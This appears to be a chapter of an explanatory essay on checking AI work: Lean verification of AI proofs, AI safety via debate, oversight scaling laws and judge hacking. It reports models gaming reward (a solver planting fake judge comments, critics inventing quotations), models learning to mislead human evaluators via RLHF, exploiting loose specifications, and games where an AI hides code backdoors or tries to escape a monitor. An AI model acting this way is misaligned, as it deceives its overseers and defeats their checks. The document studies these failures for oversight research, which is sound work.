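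In another step, on the fluid's pressure, the code proves a different bound from the manuscript's by a different argument, and does not need a theorem that the manuscript cites. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times.

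Mismatches like these are unsurprising because an AI system translating a proof revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the code proves the formal statement. If the original argument contains an error, the easiest way to get the code accepted may be to find another argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of faithful translation. They imagine a textbook that defines a number for every polynomial with whole-number coefficients in ten variables, one of which is n. The number is the smallest natural number n for which no natural-number values of the other variables make the polynomial zero. For some polynomials no such n exists, so the definition refers to nothing and has no faithful translation. They show that no algorithm can decide correctly in every case whether n exists, even with access to an imaginary device that could tell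 whether any computer program will eventually stop. They extend this result to ever more complex definitions, which is why they call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

The theorem rules out a translator that gives a correct verdict on every possible text. It does not rule out one that translates most ordinary mathematics well and flags when it is unsure, or one that asks the author to prove that her number exists, as a careful referee would. People have no general method for deciding these cases either. The theorem also gives no reason to doubt a result whose formal statement people have read and found correct.

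Evidence from practice is more worrying, because it includes mistranslated statements. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the work of checking that the translations were faithful. Meta reported that the project had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, could not find one without a fatal error. When a statement is mistranslated, code that compiles does not even establish that the textbook's theorem is true.

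### Truth without understanding

If the formal statement is right and the proof is valid, the result is true whatever the manuscript contains. Bastounis and colleagues accept this, so the dispute over Navier–Stokes is mainly about what else mathematicians should expect from a proof. They want to know why the result is true and to be able to build on it.

Readers usually learn why a theorem is true from the written argument. When that argument is unreadable or doesn't match the code, formal verification does little to help them understand why the theorem holds. They could ask an AI system to explain the code instead, and Woit reports that other groups began doing this within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code. But the AI's explanation may not match the code either.

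Mathematicians can build on some results without understanding them. A formal proof can use a verified theorem as one of its steps, much as an engineer can use a formula from a handbook. But adapting the theorem's proof to a new problem requires knowing which ideas made it work. Knowing that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down does not by itself provide new tools for understanding complicated flows. Buckmaster hopes that deeper insight into the equations will provide those tools, which could improve models of turbulence.

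Lean is very good at preventing failures like the sign error in October, which invalidated two manuscripts that depended on the manuscript containing it. But if someone adds a mistranslated definition to a shared Lean library, later proofs that use it can all be valid and still be about the wrong concept.

For many decisions, it is enough to know that something is true. A pilot can rely on a correct calculation that her aircraft can carry its load without knowing how the engineers did it. Understanding the calculation matters more when conditions change and she has to work out whether the result still applies. A formal proof helps somewhat, because its statement lists every condition, but she still has to recognise when one of them no longer holds.

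### From proofs to software

Software is the natural place to try the method outside mathematics, because a program follows exact rules. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, behaves as its specification requires. The specification is a formal description of what the program must do, and it plays the same role as the statement of a theorem. The proof took about 200,000 lines. It assumed correct hardware and a correct compiler, the program that translates human-written code into processor instructions.

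Independent testing suggests that such proofs are worth having. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with randomly generated programs and found errors in every one. The developers of CompCert, one of these compilers, had proved most of it correct, and the wrong code that the tests found came from either the unproved part or a gap in the specification. The specification left out a limit on the size of one number in a processor instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction in which the number did not fit, even though the proof was valid.

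Even a simple specification can leave out something essential. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of customers by age, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification. The company must also specify that the output contains exactly the same customers as the input. An AI system trained to satisfy specifications could learn to exploit such omissions, as the robot in Christiano and colleagues' experiment learned to appear to grasp an object.

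Specifications can also omit dangers nobody has thought of. In 2018, researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks, in which a malicious program can infer another program's secrets from tiny differences in how long the processor takes to retrieve data. A proof about what a program computes cannot rule out an attack that depends on timing. As AI systems make proofs easier to produce, people will probably need to put more of their effort into deciding what to prove.

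In the cooling programme, engineers could specify and prove that the control software never releases more than a set number of tonnes of particles in a day. They might also prove that a climate simulation solves its equations to a stated accuracy. Neither proof would show that the monsoon will survive, because the equations may not describe the real atmosphere well enough. Even the Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as endlessly divisible, while real air is made of molecules. For this reason, according to Quanta Magazine, the proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down has no immediate practical consequences.

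Evidence about the real atmosphere has to come from measurements, and people must judge how far to trust them. For claims that are hard to prove formally, researchers have proposed debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. A society choosing the temperament of its future members could not write a specification until it had decided what it wanted.

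## Can people judge arguments on matters they do not know?

A monsoon forecast can't be formally proved, so checking it means weighing evidence and arguments. This is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject, and she can't rely on the AI system that made the forecast to point out its weaknesses. In debate, a second system tries to expose the first one's mistakes, and a human judges between them.

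In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a debate between two equally capable AI systems. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge decides which system gave more true and useful information. The paper proposes debate mainly as a training method, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that systems trained to win would learn to tell the truth.

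Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might have picked Bali after Bob's first statement and Alaska after Alice's reply, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the traveller's mind. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali is better than Alaska.

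The traveller follows one line of argument through the comparison of destinations and never sees the whole comparison. If both systems argue as well as possible, the winner is the one the full comparison would have favoured.

### Narrowing a dispute

A counting example shows how the method works. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are only six. The rules require her to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Her counts must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false. Bob points to a false one, and Alice must then split that half the same way.

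| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and that 15 is 3 × 5. Four splits settle a dispute about 16 numbers, and 20 splits would settle a dispute about a million numbers. If Alice had said six and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

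The same method works for a computer simulation of a cooled planet. If two systems disagree about the result of a million-step simulation, they can compare their halfway results to find the half where the disagreement begins, then repeat the process on that half. About 20 rounds narrow the disagreement to a single step, which the judge can run. This works only if the simulation involves no randomness, and it doesn't check whether the simulation matches the real climate.

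Debate is one of several proposals for overseeing difficult work by breaking it into parts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates it to two others. In factored cognition, a person divides a task into subtasks small enough to finish in a manageable time. Iterated distillation and amplification automates a person's basic judgement and builds on it. Both depend on dividing the task well. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the AI divided up conversations so badly that none of the subtasks covered the deception. In a debate, an opponent could object to such a division, and the judge examines only the part in dispute.

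### What the mathematics promises

Irving and colleagues asked how much this could widen the range of questions a judge can decide. To make their question precise, they replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time. The number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube.

Without help, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If one system supplies an answer, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring puzzles. With a second system to object, it can settle questions of the form

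∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

This means that, for the question q, there is a statement x that the judge accepts for every reply y the opponent could make. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

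The theorem assumes that the judge never misapplies its procedure, that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning move, and that any evidence they show is genuine. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, because human judgement is fuzzier than a program and they did not expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

A judge may need to read very little of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use a method called cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of the calculation by which the judge would reach a verdict, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it. If the calculation has m steps, the number of bits (zeros and ones) that the judge must read is at most

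log₂ m + 3

This gives about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. The paper's example is about 20 bits for any question a million bits long. That is close to the minimum the paper proves for questions in which every bit matters, and a long calculation would need more. All these numbers are tiny, but people don't reach their verdicts by a calculation that anyone can write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether the result holds for real ones.

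### When nobody can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the false count. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update*.

Suppose two systems debate whether a 600-digit number, the product of two large primes, is prime. Fast tests can show that the number is not prime without finding a factor, so both systems can get the right answer. The dishonest one argues that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest system would have to find a factor to show which, and it has no practical way to do that.

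The dishonest system can then claim that the honest one's proof must also contain an error somewhere. The judge sees two long arguments, and neither system can locate the error it claims is in the other's. Checking steps at random helps little. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano think judges could learn to distrust this trick. They were more worried by their own experiments, in which people debated physics problems. They had found remedies for other kinds of dishonesty. For example, when an AI debater makes an ambiguous statement, its opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that hasn't seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder for the debater to change the meaning later. But they had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which they could apparently construct for every physics question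 they studied.

The dishonest debater starts with a sub-claim that would support his answer and that has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He supports that sub-claim with another chosen the same way, and so on. Eventually he either is defending something true or has enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

Honest arguments can be just as unwieldy. The researchers wrote out less than half of two of the honest arguments about physics, and each already had around 30 claims. Judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of the final claims to favour the honest side. An AI system may reach its answer in far fewer steps by using concepts that people lack. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version that people can judge may be too long for the system to produce.

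### Arguments that survive a few errors

Theorists have tried to design debates that an honest system can win without unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But these protocols solve a more limited class of problems.

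The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. One system, the prover, splits its claim into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then has to show that one of the probabilities is wrong, so the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. In the factoring example, the estimator could give each of the two claims a 50 per cent chance, and the prover could not improve on that without knowing where a factor lies.

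This works only if the argument is stable, so that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Suppose a claim depends on a thousand sub-claims that must all be true, and one of them is false. An estimator that can't tell which one is false would give each a probability of 99.9 per cent. A judge could hardly distinguish that from the 100 per cent that each sub-claim should get in a sound argument.

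*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out two further limits. Prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty on average over many questions, so a few answers could still be dishonest. The estimator's winning strategy may also depend on how the prover cheats, which makes training harder than if one honest strategy always worked.

Their own protocol, published in October 2026, removes both limits for the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can try to show that the argument is too sensitive to error, and if he succeeds, Alice loses. Otherwise he chooses a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. They debate that sub-claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a human can judge.

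For example, suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of the 90 relevant studies are correct and support it, and Alice says that 60 do. If the claim fails this test, at most 45 studies qualify, so Alice is wrong about at least 15 of her 60. If Bob checks one of the 60 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 studies qualify, a single error would be enough to reverse the result, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50.

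Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the debate goes through d levels of sub-claims, Bob exposes a false claim with a probability of at least

1 / ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance of exposing the false claim in one run is one in 64, so about 190 repetitions would expose it 95 per cent of the time. Checking every sub-claim at the bottom level would mean judging 90³, or 729,000, of them. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it has access only to people's judgements and not to how they reach them.

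An argument of n steps in which every step is essential has a ρ of n, so debate offers no shortcut for checking it. Mathematical proofs are usually like this, which is why a program that checks every step is valuable. Conclusions about the climate often rest on many sources of evidence and can hold even if a few of them are wrong. But the protocol assumes that everyone has already agreed how the sub-claims support the conclusion. If 60 climate simulations share the same mistake about clouds, a rule that trusts the majority will give the wrong answer even if Alice reports every result truthfully.

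### Knowledge that no argument contains

These theorems treat AI systems as better calculators than people. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues objected in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) that AI's advantage probably has more to do with learned facts about the world. They think no physical computer, however advanced, is likely to solve the hardest cases of the problems in these theorems. When AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned which patterns occur in nature.

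The objection is a good one, but calculation still matters. An AI system can finish in hours a search that would take a person a lifetime, as OpenAI's agents did in finding the Navier–Stokes proof. It doesn't need to be able to solve every problem in PSPACE to do this. Debate could help people check such work.

Debate is less useful when knowledge comes from many examples. Barnes and Christiano distinguished knowledge gained by reasoning in steps from knowledge gained by generalising from data, and said that debate mainly checks step-by-step reasoning. An AI system might recognise a dangerous storm because it resembles thousands of earlier ones, yet be unable to give an argument that a person could follow. Its opponent could ask how often such warnings had been right. The judge would then rely on the system's record, which is reasonable for predicting tomorrow's weather but much less so for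 predicting the effects of deliberately cooling the planet.

Debate can pass on facts if the judge can tell that they are genuine. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two debaters who could see the whole image argued over the answer by choosing which pixels to reveal. The debaters could not alter the pixels. Debate cannot help if nobody can reveal the evidence, as in Irving and colleagues' example of a coin toss that the judge never sees.

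Lechner and colleagues also ask how debaters could learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts alone. In some cases, opposing debaters never learn, while cooperating ones would learn after a fixed number of mistakes. For some problems, a system makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but if the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to d × k. If d is 10 and the judge is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the system could be wrong on the order of 10 per cent of the time. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, its error rate would settle at about the judge's 1 per cent. The proof concerns worst cases, so the judge's errors may do less harm in training on real questions.

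### Experiments with human judges

Experimenters usually study whether debate helps real people by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. They typically assign the system the wrong answer half the time.

In the largest recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 participants each chose between two statements about a development in science or technology that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life. In the main debate condition, people chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant.

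Guessing between two options would give 50 per cent accuracy. The judges could start below that because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. If every judge had tossed a coin after the debate, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine of the 16 percentage points. The final figure corresponds to 53 correct answers from 92 judges, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 47 to 68 per cent. Debate corrected more false beliefs than it created, but because the interval includes 50 per cent, the result doesn't show that people who read a debate do better than chance.

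The comparison with consultancy is also uncertain. The consultancy group started ten points higher and ended about nine points lower, and with so few people, the difference in final scores could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related topics. A separate group read a debate on one topic and then answered a question about another. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent after it. The researchers describe this as transfer, but the result was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests).

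Combining several people's verdicts gave the best result. When the researchers grouped judges and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. An ordinary majority vote reached 62.5 per cent. The researchers formed these groups by reanalysing existing answers, so the result needs a separate test. Weighting probably helped because confident judges were right more often. Of the most confident 28 per cent, three-quarters were right. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before it and 62.2 per cent after.

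The statements came from the researchers, and no subject experts had verified them. The statements were difficult because they concerned unfamiliar facts, so the study provides little evidence about arguments that require long chains of reasoning.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had strong views. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were sceptical. Each judged several claims, in a total of 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy.

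Debate mainly protected people from bad advice. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only about half the time when a consultant argued against it. Judges with mainstream beliefs gave up a right answer in 22.9 per cent of consultancy sessions, but in only 8.6 per cent of debates. Their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. For sceptical judges, the advantage was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant, although they improved by seven points during a debate.

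Earlier experiments recounted by Carro and colleagues suggest that much of debate's benefit comes from debaters having facts that the judge lacks. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate did better than consultancy, and in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. In both successful studies, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate without this private access in 2024, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Rahman and colleagues' results also fit this pattern, since their debaters could cite reference sources.

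### Judges who expect the AI to be right

A consultant that is wrong half the time is a weak comparison, because anyone who always trusts it scores 50 per cent. People are more likely to oversee a system they know is usually right. This makes them prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this by asking 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants could question an AI model that they knew was right most of the time. The model answered exactly three of the four questions correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting all the model's answers.

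Before the conversation, half of the participants read arguments for both answers, all written by an AI model. This made them less likely to adopt the model's own answer, and they did better when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73 per cent, against 69 per cent for the others, but the study found no significant overall benefit. Seeing both sides may therefore help people resist a wrong answer without making them better judges overall. That could still be worthwhile if an AI system's rare errors do serious harm.

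In a second experiment, people searched online to check the model's answers, some with the model's guidance and some without. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when they were wrong. So checking an independent source may not correct a reviewer's mistake if the reviewer has already seen an answer and expects it to be right.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an unreliable model did better than either did alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the success may have come from participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy works only when people know things the model doesn't, so it offers little help with questions beyond everyone's experience.

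### Which unprecedented questions suit debate?

Debate seems most useful when two systems can narrow a disagreement to something the judge can check. In the cooling programme, officials could use it to learn whether a report misquotes a study, a simulation contains a faulty step, or a spraying plan needs more aircraft than exist. They might never find such errors unaided, but they could recognise one when a system pointed it out.

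A second AI system can reveal a danger that the first left out, if it knows of the danger and can support the warning with evidence. If both systems learned from the same records and have the same gap in their knowledge, neither will mention the danger. Using different models might help a little, although Shi and colleagues found that the errors of two AI systems overlapped more with each other than an AI system's errors did with people's.

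A society choosing the temperament of its future members could use debate to test claims about the effects of each choice. But if the debate were about whether calm is better than ambition, a judge's verdict would only reflect her preference, and a system trained on her verdicts would learn to appeal to that preference.

Forecasts of the distant future are a poor fit for a different reason. If Alice and Bob disagree about the monsoon after 30 years of spraying, they may narrow the dispute to how clouds behave in air that nobody has measured. The judge can't settle that question, and choosing the argument that sounds better is risky because AI systems are already more persuasive than expert debaters.

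The way a debate is scored can make this worse. Suppose the true chance of a failed monsoon is 2 per cent. Alice puts the chance of a normal one at 98 per cent, and Bob puts it at 99.99 per cent. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to what happened, Bob wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a scoring rule that penalises overconfidence, so that on average a debater does best by giving the true probability. But applying the rule requires a known outcome, or a judge whose own estimates are good, and the governments have neither for this forecast. They could at least allow a third verdict, that the available evidence doesn't settle the question.

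## What happens to human checking as AI systems grow stronger?

A person who judges a debate between AI systems about the monsoon will be about as able next year as she is today, but the systems will probably have improved, so she may miss more of their errors. Training can also teach a system to exploit her mistakes, and the reasoning it shows her may reveal little about how it reached its answer.

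### Measuring the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the first problem. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get something past it, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating is O and the system's is S, the overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

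With equal ratings, the chance is 1 in 2. If the system is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 1 in 11. At 800 points it is 1 in 101.

Each model had a general rating and two ratings for each oversight game, one for how well it played as overseer and one for how well it played as opponent. The general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. A 400-point gap in this rating means that users would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times out of 11.

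Engels and colleagues assumed that general capability affects game skill in three stages. Below some minimum, a model can't play, and small gains in capability don't help. Above it, game skill rises in a straight line with capability. Skill levels off once the model plays as well as anyone could, as adults do at noughts and crosses. The slope of the middle stage can differ between overseers and the models they oversee. If it is steeper for overseers, oversight gets easier when both gain the same amount of general capability.

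Language models played every role in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and picks a side. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape a company's control, a second plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates and decides who won.

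Judges in Debate improved as their general capability rose, but more capable debaters were no better at winning them over. Villagers in Mafia also gained more from general capability than their opponent did. In Backdoor Code, the attacker had the harder task, but attackers gained more from general capability than inspectors did, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to spot than those from weaker models.

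These slopes matter for nested oversight, in which a trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Each overseer is more likely to win when the step is smaller, but oversight has to succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table shows this overall chance for a total gap of 400 points, assuming that game skill rises point for point with general capability.

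| Overseer's advantage when both sides are equally capable | One step of 400 | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| 600 points | 76.0% | 82.6% | 80.3% |

Nesting helps only when the game already favours the overseer. Otherwise each extra step is one more contest that the overseer will probably lose.

Engels and colleagues used their measured slopes and the best number of steps for each game to estimate the chance of success at a general gap of 400 points. It was 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames, and it fell further for stronger systems. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time.

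The risk of failure also adds up over time. If oversight had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding with each new generation of AI systems, and any failure were permanent, the chance of having avoided failure would fall below half after seven generations.

None of these percentages is an estimate of how well a human overseer would do. No people played, and the researchers had instructed the models to deceive. A system that learned deception in training may behave differently. Many of the hidden faults in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a human programmer. People also have no Chatbot Arena rating, and they don't improve when a company releases a new model. In a nested scheme, a person would supervise the first system and have to trust the rest of the chain. The study is more useful for comparing methods of oversight by whether extra capability helps the overseer more than it helps the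 system being overseen.

### Training on approval

The games treated both players as fixed, but in training the system changes in response to the judge. Suppose a judge approves 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. A system that is right 60 per cent of the time wins approval for 66 per cent of its answers. If it learns to be right 70 per cent of the time, approval rises to 72 per cent. But if it only learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge approves 60 per cent of them, approval rises to 78 per cent. Training on approval therefore favours the second change, even though it makes no answer more accurate. Researchers call it judge hacking when a system learns to win approval by exploiting a judge's errors.

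The best-known experiment on whether this happens to people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, the reward came from a reward model that predicted human preferences. For the programs, it came from two simple tests, because the researchers had noticed that people usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

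The evaluators approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, but the work was hardly more accurate. The evaluators' error rate on the programs rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. On one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The trained models had learned to invent evidence from the stories to support their answers, and to write incorrect programs that were hard to read and passed simple tests.

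In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model was never given the story. The system could rarely find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could do little except make the arguments sound better.

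When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the judge hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened stories, so the missing text was not the only cause. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. In a response printed with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the story to imitate people who have no time to read it, and that many developers also shorten texts.

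The 2024 result is now weak evidence about ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues still think the danger is real, and say it has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback. The faulty set-up also resembles an unprecedented decision. Nobody has the measurements needed to determine how the monsoon will behave after 30 years of spraying, so a system trained on approval of such forecasts would be in much the same position as a model that had lost most of the story.

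### Does a better judge help?

If judge hacking depends on the gap in ability between the system and its judge, people will become easier to fool as systems improve. If it depends mainly on the judge's own ability, a good judge might resist it for longer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used language models as judges to try to separate these explanations.

Wang trained two small models on arithmetic word problems, using a judge's approval as the reward. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. A judge accepted one solution in which the model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

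The table shows results for the smaller model, which solved 33 per cent of test problems before this training. Judge sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge at first accepted 80 per cent of correct solutions.

| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted at first | Wrong solutions accepted late in training | Model's accuracy after training |
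|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| None (correct answers as the reward) | – | – | 32% |

Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones resisted better, and within each family of models the larger judge did better. Size predicted performance poorly across families, as the last three judges show. Even the best judge accepted almost half of the wrong solutions by the end, and the model it trained was no more accurate than before.

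How quickly the judges failed is some evidence against the explanation that a wide gap in the judge's favour protects it. In one planned comparison, the first judge was about six times as large as the model it was judging, and the second about five times as large. If that explanation is right, the first judge should have lasted at least as long. But after about 26 training steps, it accepted half of the wrong solutions it would once have rejected, while the second took about 90 steps to reach that point. With 12 combinations of model and judge, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations.

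In nearly all of these combinations, the judge was larger than the model it judged, but people would be judging systems more capable than themselves. The one smaller judge was about as good at the problems as the model it judged. The study has a single author, who directed the work and checked the results, while Anthropic's Claude ran the computations and drafted the paper. For now, the study supports choosing a better judge, but it doesn't show that a human judge would remain reliable when judging a system far more capable than she is.

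### Debate as a training method

Debate helps the judge instead of replacing her, and its inventors meant it mainly for training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that use in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The judge, again a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), assessed a stronger model's solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and the stronger model was trained to win its approval. In the debate version, the stronger model also played a critic, whose reward rose when the judge rejected the solution.

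Without the critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. When training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or a critic. It also labelled some problems as flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while approval kept rising.

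With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the difference. The gain at the peak is small, but the stability could matter more, because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. They think models debating without such restrictions would probably learn to exploit the judge. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly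 fooled the judge with false objections.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered. The critic began to make up quotations and write in capitals, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply to the critique restored accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. The team also tried to fix the problem by showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, but this led to faster hacking than showing one. Christiano and colleagues had asked people for the same kind of comparison to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

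*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines the narrower question of whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge correctly label a stronger model's answer as right or wrong. The experiments involved no training and tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They compared debate with a form of consultancy in which the stronger model always defends its own answer.

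Debate helped in three of the five pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges endorsed wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting noticeably more right ones. In those pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge took the critic's objection as testimony and summarised it. These judges did much less checking of their own after a critic had objected.

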